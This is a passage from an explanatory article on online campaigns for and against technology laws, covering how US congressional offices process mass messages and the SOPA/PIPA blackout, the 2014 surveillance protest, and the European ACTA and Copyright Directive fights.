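# Online mass mobilization for and against technology rules

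## How an online campaign reaches a lawmaker

Online mass mobilization means using the internet to get many people to press a lawmaker, regulator or company on the same issue at the same time. People wrote to legislatures in bulk long before the web, but email and web forms cut the time and money this takes to almost nothing. Technology law became a regular subject of such campaigns after January 2012, when thousands of websites joined a blackout against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a US copyright bill. In a blackout, websites shut or cover their pages and direct visitors to contact lawmakers. Campaigners have since used similar methods on privacy, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike), child safety and artificial intelligence.

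Some of the best records of what happens to messages from online campaigns come from the US House of Representatives, the 435-member lower chamber of Congress.

### One message, step by step

An organizer starts by writing a call to act, which sets the issue, the target and most of the words callers will use. A typical example is 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, a page from September 2026. 5 Calls runs a click-to-call tool, a web page or app that connects people by phone to their representative and supplies a script. The page has a few paragraphs of background with links to news stories, then the script. Callers give their name, city and ZIP code, urge the member to treat AI as urgent, and pick one to three requests from a list of six, including a dedicated committee on AI and support for H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act.

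The next step is to match the person to the right office. According to the App Store listing for *5 Calls*, the app uses a person's location to find their representatives. Even small chores like this put people off. The developer of another calling tool, interviewed in Twilio's *Call Any Representative Using One Phone Number*, listed the steps as finding the site, entering your details and placing four separate calls. The developer built a single phone number to replace them all.

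Lawmakers' offices also want to know whether a caller lives in the district. 5 Calls tells people who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office will tally the call.

Email delivery is more regulated. The House runs a delivery service for advocacy vendors, the firms and groups that send messages in bulk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating with Congress* describes how campaign mail arrives through a separate secure path in a fixed data format, so staff can tell it apart from individually written letters. The House wants to keep mass mail from swamping individual mail. The *congress forms* software from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, submits House messages through this service, according to its documentation. POPVOX, which also delivers messages to Congress, requires each one to carry an issue code such as "Education"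 or "Energy", so sorting begins before staff open the messages.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating With Congress Level of Service Standards (Advocacy Vendors)* (2015), vendors must also make a good-faith effort to avoid sending duplicates, to filter spam, and to get the sender's name, address, phone number, email and district right. A vendor that sends too many duplicates has five business days to fix the problem after a warning, and the House can cut off its access. Meeting these standards doesn't establish who wrote a message or how strongly the sender feels about it.

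Junior staff and interns usually then log the message. *Managing constituent correspondence*, by the political scientist Claire Abernathy, draws on surveys and interviews with staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Correspondence software records emails automatically, and 95% of the offices kept a record of every letter and email. Staff have to type in phone calls by hand, and only 79% of offices did so. The figure was 9% for Facebook messages and 6% for Twitter, though both may well have changed since then.

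Abernathy found that 89% of offices tagged the issue a constituent raised, but only 65% noted which side the constituent took. Roughly a third of offices could therefore record a message opposing a copyright bill the same way as one supporting it.

Most offices summarize these records in a regular mail report for other staff. In Abernathy's sample, 34% of offices listed every issue in the report, 49% listed only the issues with the most mail, and 17% left issues out. Only nine offices specified that they separated the mail into for and against. *Put Your Tactics to the Test*, from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, cites research finding that fewer than half of members see the report. Only a minority of offices give the member the running tally that many callers imagine.

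A campaign also looks smaller to each House office than its total suggests, because nobody combines the mail counts across offices. In written testimony to a subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ken Ward (2025), the head of the House's in-house digital team, said that each office analyzes trends in its own mail by hand and only for itself. A campaign that generates 100,000 emails can announce that total, but if they are spread evenly over 435 districts, each office receives about 230.

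The Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026) records a December 2025 hearing at which Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, put the number of constituent calls to Congress at more than 81 million a year. The political scientist Michael Neblo presented a survey of 1,000 citizens in which at most one in five had contacted their member in the previous year. He complained that members hear mainly from organized interests and party activists while everyone else stays quiet. A mail tally counts people whom somebody managed to reach and prompt, so it is a poor estimate of what the district thinks.

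The last step is the office's reply. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Addressing Common Mail Issues* advises offices to group campaigns by broad policy area and write one good answer for each area, rather than a new letter for every campaign.

Congressional offices and the groups that lobby them now both use AI. Congressional staff use chatbots to sort constituent mail, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. House guidance forbids giving a chatbot constituents' information, so staff may use one to draft a reply only if they don't identify the recipient. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules. Keeping Pace, a newsletter about technology in legislatures, reports that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks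 on a user's behalf, for constituent outreach.

Sending more messages has not won more attention from supporters. *Beyond the Send* (2026), by FiscalNote, which sells advocacy software, reports that advocacy email grew 15% in 2025 and text messages grew 42%, while the shares of people who opened the messages and acted on them both slipped.

### Five channels

A petition is a list of names under one demand. Signing takes seconds, and signers need not live near the official they are petitioning. The official has no obligation to respond, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *From Petitions to Decisions* noted of the people targeted by petitions on Change.org. Much of a petition's value comes from the public signature count and, often, a list of supporters the organizer can contact again.

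A template message is a pre-written email, letter or comment that a campaign offers for people to send in their own name. Unlike a petition signature, each message reaches the sender's own representative separately, and the office has to log it and usually answers it. Nine in ten professional advocates surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation named mass email as a primary strategy. Controlled studies of whether these messages change votes are discussed later.

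A phone call takes more effort than an email for both the caller and the office, because someone has to answer it. 5 Calls tells users to expect a staffer, keep the call under a minute and state their position clearly enough for the staffer to tally it. The office has no record of the call unless the staffer makes one. Calls also tie up phone lines, so a few hundred in a morning can disrupt an office in a way that a few hundred emails cannot.

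The public comment docket, the official file in which a regulator collects the public's views on a proposed rule, belongs to a different branch of government. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to the significant points in them, and a court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Legally, the docket is therefore a file of arguments and evidence, and ten thousand copies of one comment raise only one point. The copies may still alarm the officials who read them, but a single technical comment that exposes an error can matter more in court.

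Only official petitions compel an answer. The UK government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that pass 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 a committee considers them for debate. In the European Union, a citizens' initiative with a million valid signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member countries, obliges the European Commission to explain what it will do and why. Both the UK government and the Commission can refuse what the petition asks for.

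### Who organizes, and who pays

Permanent digital-rights groups keep staff and mailing lists between campaigns. Fight for the Future appears most often in the American cases. Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded it in 2011, and it has a lobbying arm, which may lobby freely, and an education fund, which can take tax-deductible gifts but faces limits on lobbying. For the year to June 2024, ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Inc* shows revenue of $832,603 for the lobbying arm, 84% of it from contributions, and ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Education Fund* shows $1.93 million for the education fund, 99% from contributions. The organization is small by Washington standards, and the lobbying arm's income is unsteady, since it took in about $2.5 million two years earlier. The group's supporters' page credits foundations and lists individual and organizational donors in tiers from $1,000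 to $50,000 and up. Grantable's *Fight for the Future Education Fund*, compiled from tax filings, includes the Ford Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation among the funders.

General petition networks campaign on any subject and turn to technology when their members care about it. Avaaz says that small online donations now fund its whole budget and that it refuses money from governments and corporations. ProPublica's *Avaaz Foundation* lists its 2023 revenue as $28.7 million, roughly ten times the combined revenue of Fight for the Future's two arms. Change.org is more of a platform, where anyone can start a petition. According to the *Change.org petition guide*, a nonprofit foundation owns the site, which gets its income from monthly memberships and from users who pay to promote petitions.

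Companies with many users don't need a mailing list, because they can show an appeal to people who open the product for other reasons. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, did this during the SOPA blackout. These companies pay for such campaigns out of their ordinary business, and they usually have a direct stake in the law they are asking users to write about.

Paid advocacy firms sell mobilization as a service. CiviClick, based in Washington, D.C., advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times report in Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that its client in one California fight was Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm that also represents the parent company of a gas utility. That connection alone does not show who ultimately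 paid. In *Corporate grassroots*, the sociologist Edward Walker (2014) found that corporations are the leading source of business for public affairs consultants in general.

Individuals can also build a tool with little backing. Nick O'Neill and Rebecca Kaufman, a married couple, launched 5 Calls in early 2017 with friends and volunteers. 5 Calls' *About us* states openly that the scripts argue a progressive position. The project, now a nonprofit, runs on donations and volunteer work.

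Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is paid or fabricated activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Using paid organizers or a template does not by itself make a campaign astroturf. A firm that openly works for a trade association and gets real customers to send a form letter has organized people, even if they do little. The campaign becomes astroturf when the firm hides the sponsor so that the letters pass for a spontaneous outcry, or signs letters with the names of people who never agreed to them. A lawmaker's office can catch some fabricated names by checking addresses, but a hidden sponsor behind real and willing constituents is much harder to detect because every message is genuine.

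### Why blocking is easier than passing

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. In simplified form, an ordinary bill in the US Congress has to survive six of them:

1. a House committee;
2. a vote of the full House, if its leaders schedule one;
3. a Senate committee;
4. the full Senate, where it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate;
5. agreement between the two chambers on a single text;
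6. the president, whose veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a bill must pass six stages and has an independent 80% chance of passing each one. Its chance of becoming law is then about 26%. Supporters who guarantee its passage at one stage raise that chance to about 33%, while opponents who defeat it at any stage reduce the chance to zero.

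In practice, the stages are not independent. The same party may control several of them, which helps a bill its leaders want, and lawmakers can attach a proposal to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Even so, blocking a bill is still easier than passing one. Opponents can choose the stage at which they fight it, and they often win if Congress does nothing, because bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress.

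Timing adds to the opponents' advantage. Salience, the amount of attention the public is paying to an issue, rarely stays high for long. Opponents need it to be high for one vote, or for the few days when leaders decide whether to hold a vote. Supporters need it to be high repeatedly over months, or they need allies in the legislature who keep working after the calls stop. High salience doesn't imply agreement, since a subject can draw a lot of mail because two camps are fighting over it. But a subject with low salience may never appear in the mail report in offices that list only their top issues.

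The six stages a bill must pass to become law also protect it from repeal, because a repeal bill must pass all of them too. A regulator's rule is less protected, since later commissioners can undo it by opening a new docket and voting again.

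## The SOPA and PIPA blackout, 2012

On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other websites staged a blackout to protest SOPA, a copyright bill in the US House, and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). Two days later congressional leaders postponed both bills, and neither ever came to a floor vote.

### What the bills required

Both bills mainly targeted foreign websites that sold counterfeit goods or gave away American films and music. Copyright owners could already demand that an online service take down a specific infringing file, and US customs agents had seized 350 domain names since mid-2010. Neither tool worked well against a site registered and run abroad. The bills therefore put duties on the American companies that such sites relied on.

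Under SOPA, the Attorney General could ask a federal court for an order against a foreign infringing site. As the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* (2012) explains, four kinds of company then had five days to act once they received the order:

- Internet providers had to keep their US subscribers from reaching the site, including by stopping its domain name from leading to its numerical address.
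- Search engines had to stop showing direct links to it.
- Payment firms had to stop processing payments to it from US customers.
- Advertising services had to stop placing ads on it or for it.

SOPA also gave copyright and trademark owners a faster option that covered American as well as foreign sites. An owner could send a notice to a payment or advertising firm without going to court, and the firm had five days to cut off the site. If the site's operator replied with a counter-notice, the owner had to sue. PIPA required owners to get a court order first.

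Opponents objected most to domain name blocking and to SOPA's definition of an offending site. It covered any site whose operator took deliberate steps to avoid confirming that users were probably infringing copyright. Critics argued that sites such as YouTube would have to police everything their users uploaded, which existing law did not require. Network engineers warned that blocking would conflict with DNSSEC, a security protocol that lets a computer check that a domain name leads to the right address. They also said users could still reach a blocked site by typing its numerical address. Supporters replied that companies already filtered spam and malware without harming the internet. They also said that only the Attorney General could have a site blocked, and that court rules gave site owners notice and a hearing in all but urgent cases.

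The film and recording industries' trade associations, the US Chamber of Commerce and several entertainment unions backed the bills. The Chamber estimated that piracy cost the US economy $58 billion a year and more than 370,000 jobs. At a House hearing on November 16, 2011, Maria Pallante, the head of the US Copyright Office, thanked the sponsors for introducing SOPA (*Statement of Maria A. Pallante*, 2011). Supporters had reason to expect the bills to pass easily, because Congress had strengthened copyright enforcement several times since 1998 and the United States had just helped negotiate ACTA, an international treaty on counterfeiting and copyright.

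### Seventeen months of organizing

*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) is the most detailed record of the campaign. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, and his team searched an archive of online media for the names of the bills, then ran a program that followed the links in every matching story until it found no new ones. They collected 9,757 stories published between September 2010 and January 2012. They mapped which sites linked to which in each period and used incoming links as a measure of prominence. To check the maps, they read many of the stories and talked to people involved.

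Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, introduced the first bill, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA), on September 20, 2010. The technology sites CNET, Wired and Techdirt published critical stories the same day. Traditional media ignored the bill, apart from one story in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. A week later EFF posted a letter from 87 internet engineers who opposed the bill. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, started a petition that eventually collected more than 300,000 signatures.

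In November 2010 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved COICA. Patrick Ruffini, a consultant who built online campaigns for the political right, launched the group Don't Censor the Net to organize conservative opponents. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, then placed a hold on the bill, meaning he would object if leaders tried to bring it up by unanimous consent. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

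Leahy introduced the successor bill, PIPA, on May 12, 2011. The committee approved it two weeks later, and Wyden placed a hold on it too. In June the investment firm Union Square Ventures organized a letter from venture capitalists who argued that PIPA would endanger innovation. The subject still drew little attention, with just over 60 stories and websites on Benkler's June map.

Representative Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced SOPA on October 26, 2011. Fight for the Future, a new organization, released a video that week urging viewers to contact Congress. Its founders then joined Demand Progress, EFF and other groups to run American Censorship Day on November 16. Participating sites "censored" their own pages and sent visitors to a page where they could contact their representatives. The blogging service Tumblr built a tool that connected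 its users to their representatives automatically. The organizers later used the same model for the January blackout.

Business support began to weaken when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, withdrew its backing on November 21. In mid-December the House Judiciary Committee spent two days on SOPA, with 60 amendments filed, and adjourned without finishing. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid still scheduled a vote for January 24 on ending debate over whether to take up PIPA.

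The committee then published a list of SOPA's corporate supporters to show that the bill was good for business. Opponents used the list to choose companies to pressure. On December 22, a Reddit user announced a plan to move 51 domain names away from Go Daddy, a company that registers website addresses and supported SOPA, and proposed a day for others to do the same. Go Daddy dropped its support the next day. Video game fans and developers put similar pressure on game companies.

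Fight for the Future's staff proposed a blackout while calling in to a meeting at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, according to a tenth-anniversary email from the group that quotes Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick. Reddit's administrators announced on January 10 that they would shut the site on the 18th. In December, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had asked the encyclopedia's volunteer editors about a shutdown. More than 2,000 took part in the decision, and about 90% favored joining the blackout.

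On January 14 the White House answered a petition with more than 50,000 signatures by saying it would not support a bill that reduced freedom of expression or increased cybersecurity risks.

During the blackout, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page and a tool for looking up members of Congress. Google kept its search engine running but covered its logo with a black bar that linked to a petition. On January 20, Reid postponed the Senate vote "in light of recent events," and Smith postponed work on SOPA minutes later.

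One of Benkler and colleagues' main findings is that less visible sites reached a much larger audience through an "attention backbone" of higher-traffic sites that linked to them. On January 3, for example, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a post rebutting the $58 billion estimate. Few sites linked to it directly, but Techdirt and EFF did, and Reddit users then shared Techdirt's story. Over the whole period, Techdirt received 337 incoming links, more than any other source, compared with 78 for The New York Times.

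These links show what people writing about the bills chose to cite, which may differ from what persuaded the public or Congress. The team did not measure readership and left out Facebook, Twitter, email and private meetings, so the maps miss much of the coordination. They do show that the campaign was small for most of its duration, with about a third of all the stories appearing in the week of the blackout.

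### How big the protest was

The next day, Fight for the Future published its first totals: more than 115,000 participating websites, 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, as the journalist William New (2012) reported in *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say*. As an organizer, the group had an interest in reporting large numbers, and several of its figures conflict with other counts.

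The lowest estimate of participating websites is roughly 7,000, from *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?* (Matter and Stutzer, 2016), a University of Basel study. The study describes these sites as having temporarily shut down, whereas EFF's figure of 115,000 covers sites that altered their pages in any way, including around 45,000 blogs hosted by WordPress.com. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but the lower figure isn't strictly a count of shutdowns either, because it includes Google, which stayed online.

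The number of phone calls is even less certain. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that the blackout page reached 162 million people and that more than 8 million US readers looked up contact details for their members of Congress. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) presumed that this led to tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of calls. TechYes' *Not many of us actually fought on the day we fight back*, a repost of a 2014 news story, gives Fight for the Future's estimate as 8 million people who "attempted or placed a call." By the tenth anniversary, Fight for the Future claimed more than 8 million phone calls, 80 times its original figure.

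Congress could not have answered eight million calls. That is about 15,000 for each of its 535 members, and a staffer who took one call a minute for ten hours would get through 600. The original figure of 100,000 is fewer than 200 per member, which is plausible for completed calls, though many more people may have tried without getting through. Matter and Stutzer cite a press estimate of 2,000 attempted calls a second at the peak.

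Estimates of the number of emails sent range from 400,000 to 4 million. The lowest is incomplete if EFF is right that people sent more than a million through its site alone. Google's count of about 4.5 million petition signatures is one of the better-defined figures, but signing took only seconds. The counts are all consistent with the protest reaching several million people, but none reliably shows how many constituents contacted an average congressional office.

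### What changed in Congress

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, kept a public database of where each member of Congress stood on the bills. It classified members by whether they sponsored the bills and how they had voted on earlier versions and alternatives (*SOPA Opera*, 2012). *SOPA Opera Update* counts 80 supporters and 31 opponents at the start of January 18. By early the next day there were 65 supporters, 101 opponents, and 41 members "leaning no," a category ProPublica had added that day. No member announced new support on the day of the blackout, and the new opponents came from both parties.

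Most of the change came from members who had not taken a position before, since opponents rose by 70 while supporters fell by only 15. Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members* breaks down ProPublica's count on the evening of January 19 by chamber. The House had 100 opponents and 26 supporters, but the Senate still had 37 supporters and 22 opponents. Support from some of those senators was mostly nominal. Ben Cardin of Maryland had said he would not vote for PIPA as written, but ProPublica still counted him as a supporter because he had not withdrawn as a co-sponsor.

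Matter and Stutzer used the same episode to test whether public attention weakens the influence of campaign donors. They start from a simple model of what a member gains by taking a position:

S = βΔc + ρΔv − o

Here S is the total gain in electoral support. Δc is the extra campaign money the position brings in, and β converts that money into support. Δv is the number of votes the position would win if voters knew about it, ρ is the chance that a voter does know, and o is the time the member could have spent on something else. When ρ is close to zero, the votes have almost no effect and donors determine the member's position. A sudden rise in ρ should make the money matter less.

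Researchers normally can't test this by comparing well-known bills with obscure ones, because the bills differ in other ways too. The blackout raised attention to the same two bills almost overnight, so the economists treated it as a natural experiment. They collected 598 public statements and recorded the last known position of 534 members before and after January 18. For each member, they also calculated donations from the film, television and music industry over the previous year minus donations from the computer and internet industry.

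Before the blackout, 69 members of Congress were on record for the bills, 48 were against and 387 had made no public statement that the researchers could find. From the blackout through the end of February, 205 spoke against the bills and 3 in favor. Twenty-one members switched from support to opposition, and none switched the other way.

Before the blackout, about $30,000 more from the copyright side was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher probability that a member of Congress publicly supported the bills, a large difference given that only 13% of members did so. After the blackout, the association almost disappeared.

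The result for supporters is weak on its own because only 3 were left, too few to show much about whether donations predicted support. The result for opponents is stronger because the group is large. By the study's estimates, a $30,000 lead in copyright-industry money lowered a member's odds of speaking against the bills, rather than staying silent, by about 70% before the blackout and about 3% afterwards.

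That pattern fits the theory well, but donors may give to members who already agree with them, so the earlier relationship doesn't prove that money bought positions. Adding a measure of how many local donors worked in each industry left the effect of donations intact, which makes one alternative explanation less likely. The study also covers only what members said, because there was never a vote.

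### Why the bills failed

The organizers say public pressure stopped the bills. The timing supports them, since 70 members of Congress announced their opposition in about a day, after most had said nothing for months. Benkler and colleagues call the January 18 protest and the Wikipedia blackout the core interventions that blocked the bills, but stress that the previous 17 months laid the groundwork. Campaigners had already shifted the debate from piracy and jobs to censorship, built the websites that directed people to Congress, and recruited allies on the left and right.

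A more skeptical account is that Google and other technology companies simply beat Hollywood at lobbying. The technology companies had a clear financial interest, because the bills would have imposed new duties on search engines and sites that host users' uploads. Google also funded many of the internet-rights groups in those years, as Sifry (2022) notes in *Jan 18, 2012*, a retrospective based on interviews with people involved.

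The donation figures don't support the idea that technology money drove the switch. The two industries gave similar amounts to members of Congress, about $1 million a month each. The link between donations and positions nearly vanished in January, when it should have grown stronger if technology money had been the cause.

Google's reach is harder to dismiss than its donations. A link on its home page produced more than 4 million signatures in a day, which no campaign group could have done alone. But Google joined publicly only in the later stages. Wikipedia had no comparable commercial interest, and its volunteers decided to join after a long public debate. The campaign needed both the small groups that started it and the large sites that spread it, and neither study can separate their effects. Matter and Stutzer describe the blackout as a form of lobbying available to interest groups that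 control part of the media.

The bills may also have been failing already. During the protest, the New York Times reported that "no one expects [SOPA] to get 60 votes" in the Senate (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). Wyden was planning to filibuster PIPA. The White House had objected, six Republican co-sponsors had written a letter of concern, and Leahy had offered to have the impact of domain blocking studied before it took effect.

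This explains why the bills were vulnerable, but much of their trouble came from the same campaign as the blackout. The White House statement was a reply to an online petition, and the six co-sponsors cited complaints from constituents. In mid-January, Reid was still planning to hold the vote. Even after the blackout, Fight for the Future's own count was at least 36 senators opposed, short of the 41 needed to be sure of blocking PIPA. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the protest, but most likely a weakened bill became too politically damaging to defend.

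Wyden's role deserves more attention than it gets. He placed his first hold in November 2010, when only about 100 organizations and individuals had written about COICA online. The protesters needed someone in Congress to delay the bill, because without his hold the Senate might have passed it more than a year before most Wikipedia readers had heard of the issue.

Benkler and colleagues are careful not to overextend the lesson. The subject appealed to people who were unusually good at using the internet, and the task was "blocking a discrete legislative proposal in a veto-rich environment," where a bill can be stopped at many points. They call it a case study "under the most favorable conditions."

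Congress did not revive either bill, but one smaller part of SOPA returned in a narrower form. SOPA would have raised the criminal penalties for unauthorized streaming. In December 2020, as part of a large spending bill, Congress made it a felony to run a commercial pirate streaming service.

### The Day We Fight Back, 2014

Two years later many of the same groups tried the method against government surveillance. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Demand Progress, Fight for the Future and others organized a day of protest for February 11, 2014, called The Day We Fight Back.

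The turnout was much smaller. The Daily Dot reported that morning that just over 6,000 websites had joined and that participants had sent over 125,000 emails, with street protests in 15 countries. The final totals would have been higher, but 6,000 sites is about a twentieth of the 115,000 that Fight for the Future claimed for SOPA. Google issued a statement supporting the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit the NSA's collection of records, but did not black out its pages. Without the biggest sites, the organizers mostly reached people who already followed the issue.

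Congress had responded within days in 2012, but this time it took 16 months. It passed a version of the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, just after the legal authority for the phone records program expired. The protest may have helped keep attention on the issue, but the deadline was a more direct cause.

The organizers also had a harder task in 2014. They had wanted Congress to do nothing in 2012, but now the surveillance was already happening, so they needed a new law. The veto points that had helped them stop SOPA worked against them.

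Sifry asked several people involved why nothing like the blackout had happened again. Holmes Wilson, a co-founder of Fight for the Future, said it had always been harder to engage people on privacy, partly because they felt they could do so little about it. After SOPA, his group had set up a network, the Internet Defense League, to keep supporters together. He found that each new threat differed so much from SOPA that it needed a new explanation and a different coalition.

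Cory Doctorow, a writer who has long worked with EFF, argued that technology firms sided with their users in 2012 because they were still competing for them and could easily lose them. By 2022 a few of those firms had grown dominant and were lobbying for their own interests, so campaigners often had to fight the companies whose home pages had made the blackout possible.

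## Two European copyright fights: ACTA and the Copyright Directive

The European Parliament faced two large online campaigns over copyright within seven years. In July 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks, less than six months after the SOPA blackout in the United States. In March 2019 it passed the Copyright Directive, although about five million people had signed a petition against it and tens of thousands had marched in German cities three days before the vote. Several digital-rights groups worked on both campaigns.

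### What ACTA required

The United States and Japan began informal talks on counterfeiting in 2006. By June 2008 the European Union and eight other countries had joined them in formal negotiations over minimum standards for enforcing trademarks and copyright. Article 23 of ACTA's final text required criminal penalties for copyright piracy on a commercial scale, including activity that brought only an indirect economic advantage (Farrand 2015). Article 27 applied the penalties to infringement online. Opponents said these provisions would criminalize ordinary file-sharers, and that the treaty's rules on counterfeit goods would obstruct trade in generic medicines.

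ACTA's final text was narrower than the drafts that first alarmed critics. A draft from April 2010 would have covered deliberate copying with no financial motive. But the negotiators had worked in secret. Many legislators knew little about the talks, while "cleared advisors" from companies such as IBM and Time Warner could read the documents. The public first learned what was under discussion from a WikiLeaks release in May 2008.

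### From Warsaw to Strasbourg

Opponents in Brussels had campaigned against ACTA for two years before most Europeans heard of it. Crespy and Parks, in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, reconstruct the campaign from 18 interviews, mostly with members of the European Parliament (MEPs), their assistants and activists who opposed the treaty. In early 2010, groups including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and France's La Quadrature du Net teamed up with the Greens, whose parliamentary group then included the Swedish Pirate Party. They first campaigned against the secrecy of the talks, because MEPs who disagreed about copyright could agree that they should see the text. In March, a large majority of MEPs backed a resolution demanding the documents.

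ACTA's opponents lost when the European Parliament considered the treaty's content in November 2010. A year later, they were becoming discouraged and looking for ways to challenge it in court.

The EU and 22 of its member states, including Poland, signed ACTA on January 26, 2012. Poles had begun protesting in the streets a few days earlier. Polish legislators from a left-libertarian party wore Guy Fawkes masks in the chamber, and by early February between 10,000 and 20,000 people were protesting in Warsaw. The prime minister announced that Poland would not ratify the treaty. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia also halted ratification, and Germany said it would wait for the European Parliament. Crespy and Parks found that the protesters had no connection to the Brussels groups. They link the strength of feeling in the region to memories of communist rule,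 in contrast to which the internet seemed a free space.

Meanwhile the petition network Avaaz was collecting signatures against ACTA. Its petition had one standard text and asked only for a name and an email address, as Novinite's *NGO Starts anti-ACTA Petition* (2012) reported. It had more than 2.4 million signatures from around the world when the European Parliament received it in late February, and 2.8 million by July. According to the Parliament's *Parliament to receive 2.4 million petition signatures against ACTA* (2012), the petitions committee could ask the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for a preliminary investigation, or write a report for a vote.

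The retreat of the national governments strengthened the Brussels groups' position. EDRi, which had a reputation for expertise, lobbied receptive members of the center-right European People's Party (EPP), while groups with grassroots supporters approached undecided Social Democrats and Liberals. The Parliament's rapporteur, the MEP responsible for steering the treaty through, resigned and accused the right of rushing the vote before the public noticed. The new rapporteur, David Martin, organized debates that helped bring the Social Democrats into opposition in April. Protesters held a day of action in 120 cities on June 9, and five parliamentary committees advised against the treaty (Jasserand, 2012, *European Parliament*).

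On July 4, 2012, the EPP asked to delay the vote until the EU's top court had ruled on whether ACTA was compatible with the EU treaties, but a majority refused. The Parliament then rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, many of them from members who had wanted the delay. This was the Parliament's first use of its power under the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, to reject an international trade agreement. The European Parliament (2012) described "unprecedented direct lobbying" by thousands of citizens through demonstrations, emails and phone calls. ACTA never took effect, and only Japan ratified it.

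### How Dür and Mateo explain the defeat

ACTA had the support of large business associations and the film and music industries. Its opponents had little money and were often badly organized. In the conference paper *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, the political scientists Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo set out to explain why the weaker side won. They drew on 80 interviews from late 2012 and early 2013 with groups on both sides, including groups in five countries and European and transnational organizations.

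The published study, by Dür and Mateo (2014), describes how a few citizen groups drew public attention to ACTA, which brought in more groups, until the growing opposition persuaded governments and MEPs to abandon the treaty. Businesses were poorly placed to respond because they were used to lobbying privately. *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership* (Eliasson, 2015), which applies the same approach to a later trade deal, quotes another part of the explanation: companies that sell to consumers don't want their names on an unpopular cause, so they leave the public argument to their trade associations.

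The evidence includes interviews with both sides, so it does not rest only on the winners' account. Still, this is a single case, and the effect of salience is hard to isolate because governments split at the same time and the Parliament was eager to use a new power. Crespy and Parks put more weight on allies inside the Parliament, who had been building a coalition since 2010 and were ready to use the protests when they came. The Copyright Directive was also salient but passed, which suggests that salience alone is not enough to defeat a measure.

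### The upload-filter article

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2016. At the time, a platform such as YouTube generally had to remove an infringing file only when the copyright owner asked. Record companies and collecting societies, which collect royalties for artists, complained of a "value gap" between what platforms earned from music and video and what they paid for it. Article 13 would make platforms responsible for keeping unlicensed work off their sites. Copyright owners expected that platforms would have to negotiate licenses if they were liable for what users posted.

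Opponents called Article 13 the upload filter. A large platform receives too many files for people to check, so it would have to scan each one against a database of copyrighted works. The Commission's text explicitly called for such technology. As Corporate Europe Observatory's *Copyright Directive* (2018) recounts, critics warned that software could not tell a pirated clip from a parody or a quotation. The UN's special rapporteur on free expression said filtering mandates were likely to amount to censorship before publication. A network of copyright academics feared the rule would entrench YouTube, which already had a filter, because new competitors would have to build or buy one.

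Article 11, which opponents called the "link tax," gave news publishers a right to payment when aggregators used their text. The rest of the directive was less contentious and included some provisions that digital-rights groups wanted, such as easier data mining for researchers.

The first rapporteur, Therese Comodini, a Maltese conservative, proposed dropping the publishers' right and greatly reducing the role of filters, then left for national politics. Her successor, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, restored a publishers' right and strengthened Article 13. His version no longer mentioned filtering technology, but critics said the liability it placed on platforms would make them use filters anyway. The Legal Affairs Committee approved it on June 20, 2018.

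### The votes

Under the Parliament's rules, a committee can open negotiations with the national governments unless a tenth of MEPs object, in which case everyone votes. Opponents got the objections they needed. They ran a website, SaveYourInternet, that helped people email, call or tweet at MEPs, and the Italian Wikipedia blacked out its pages two days before the vote. The Parliament then rejected the committee's mandate. Opponents lost every later vote:

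| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2018 | Negotiate on the committee's text | 278 | 318 | 31 |
| September 12, 2018 | EPP amendments to Article 13 | 366 | 297 | – |
| September 12, 2018 | EPP amendments to Article 11 | 393 | 279 | – |
| September 12, 2018 | The Parliament's whole negotiating position | 438 | 226 | 39 |
| March 26, 2019 | Consider amendments to the final text | 312 | 317 | – |
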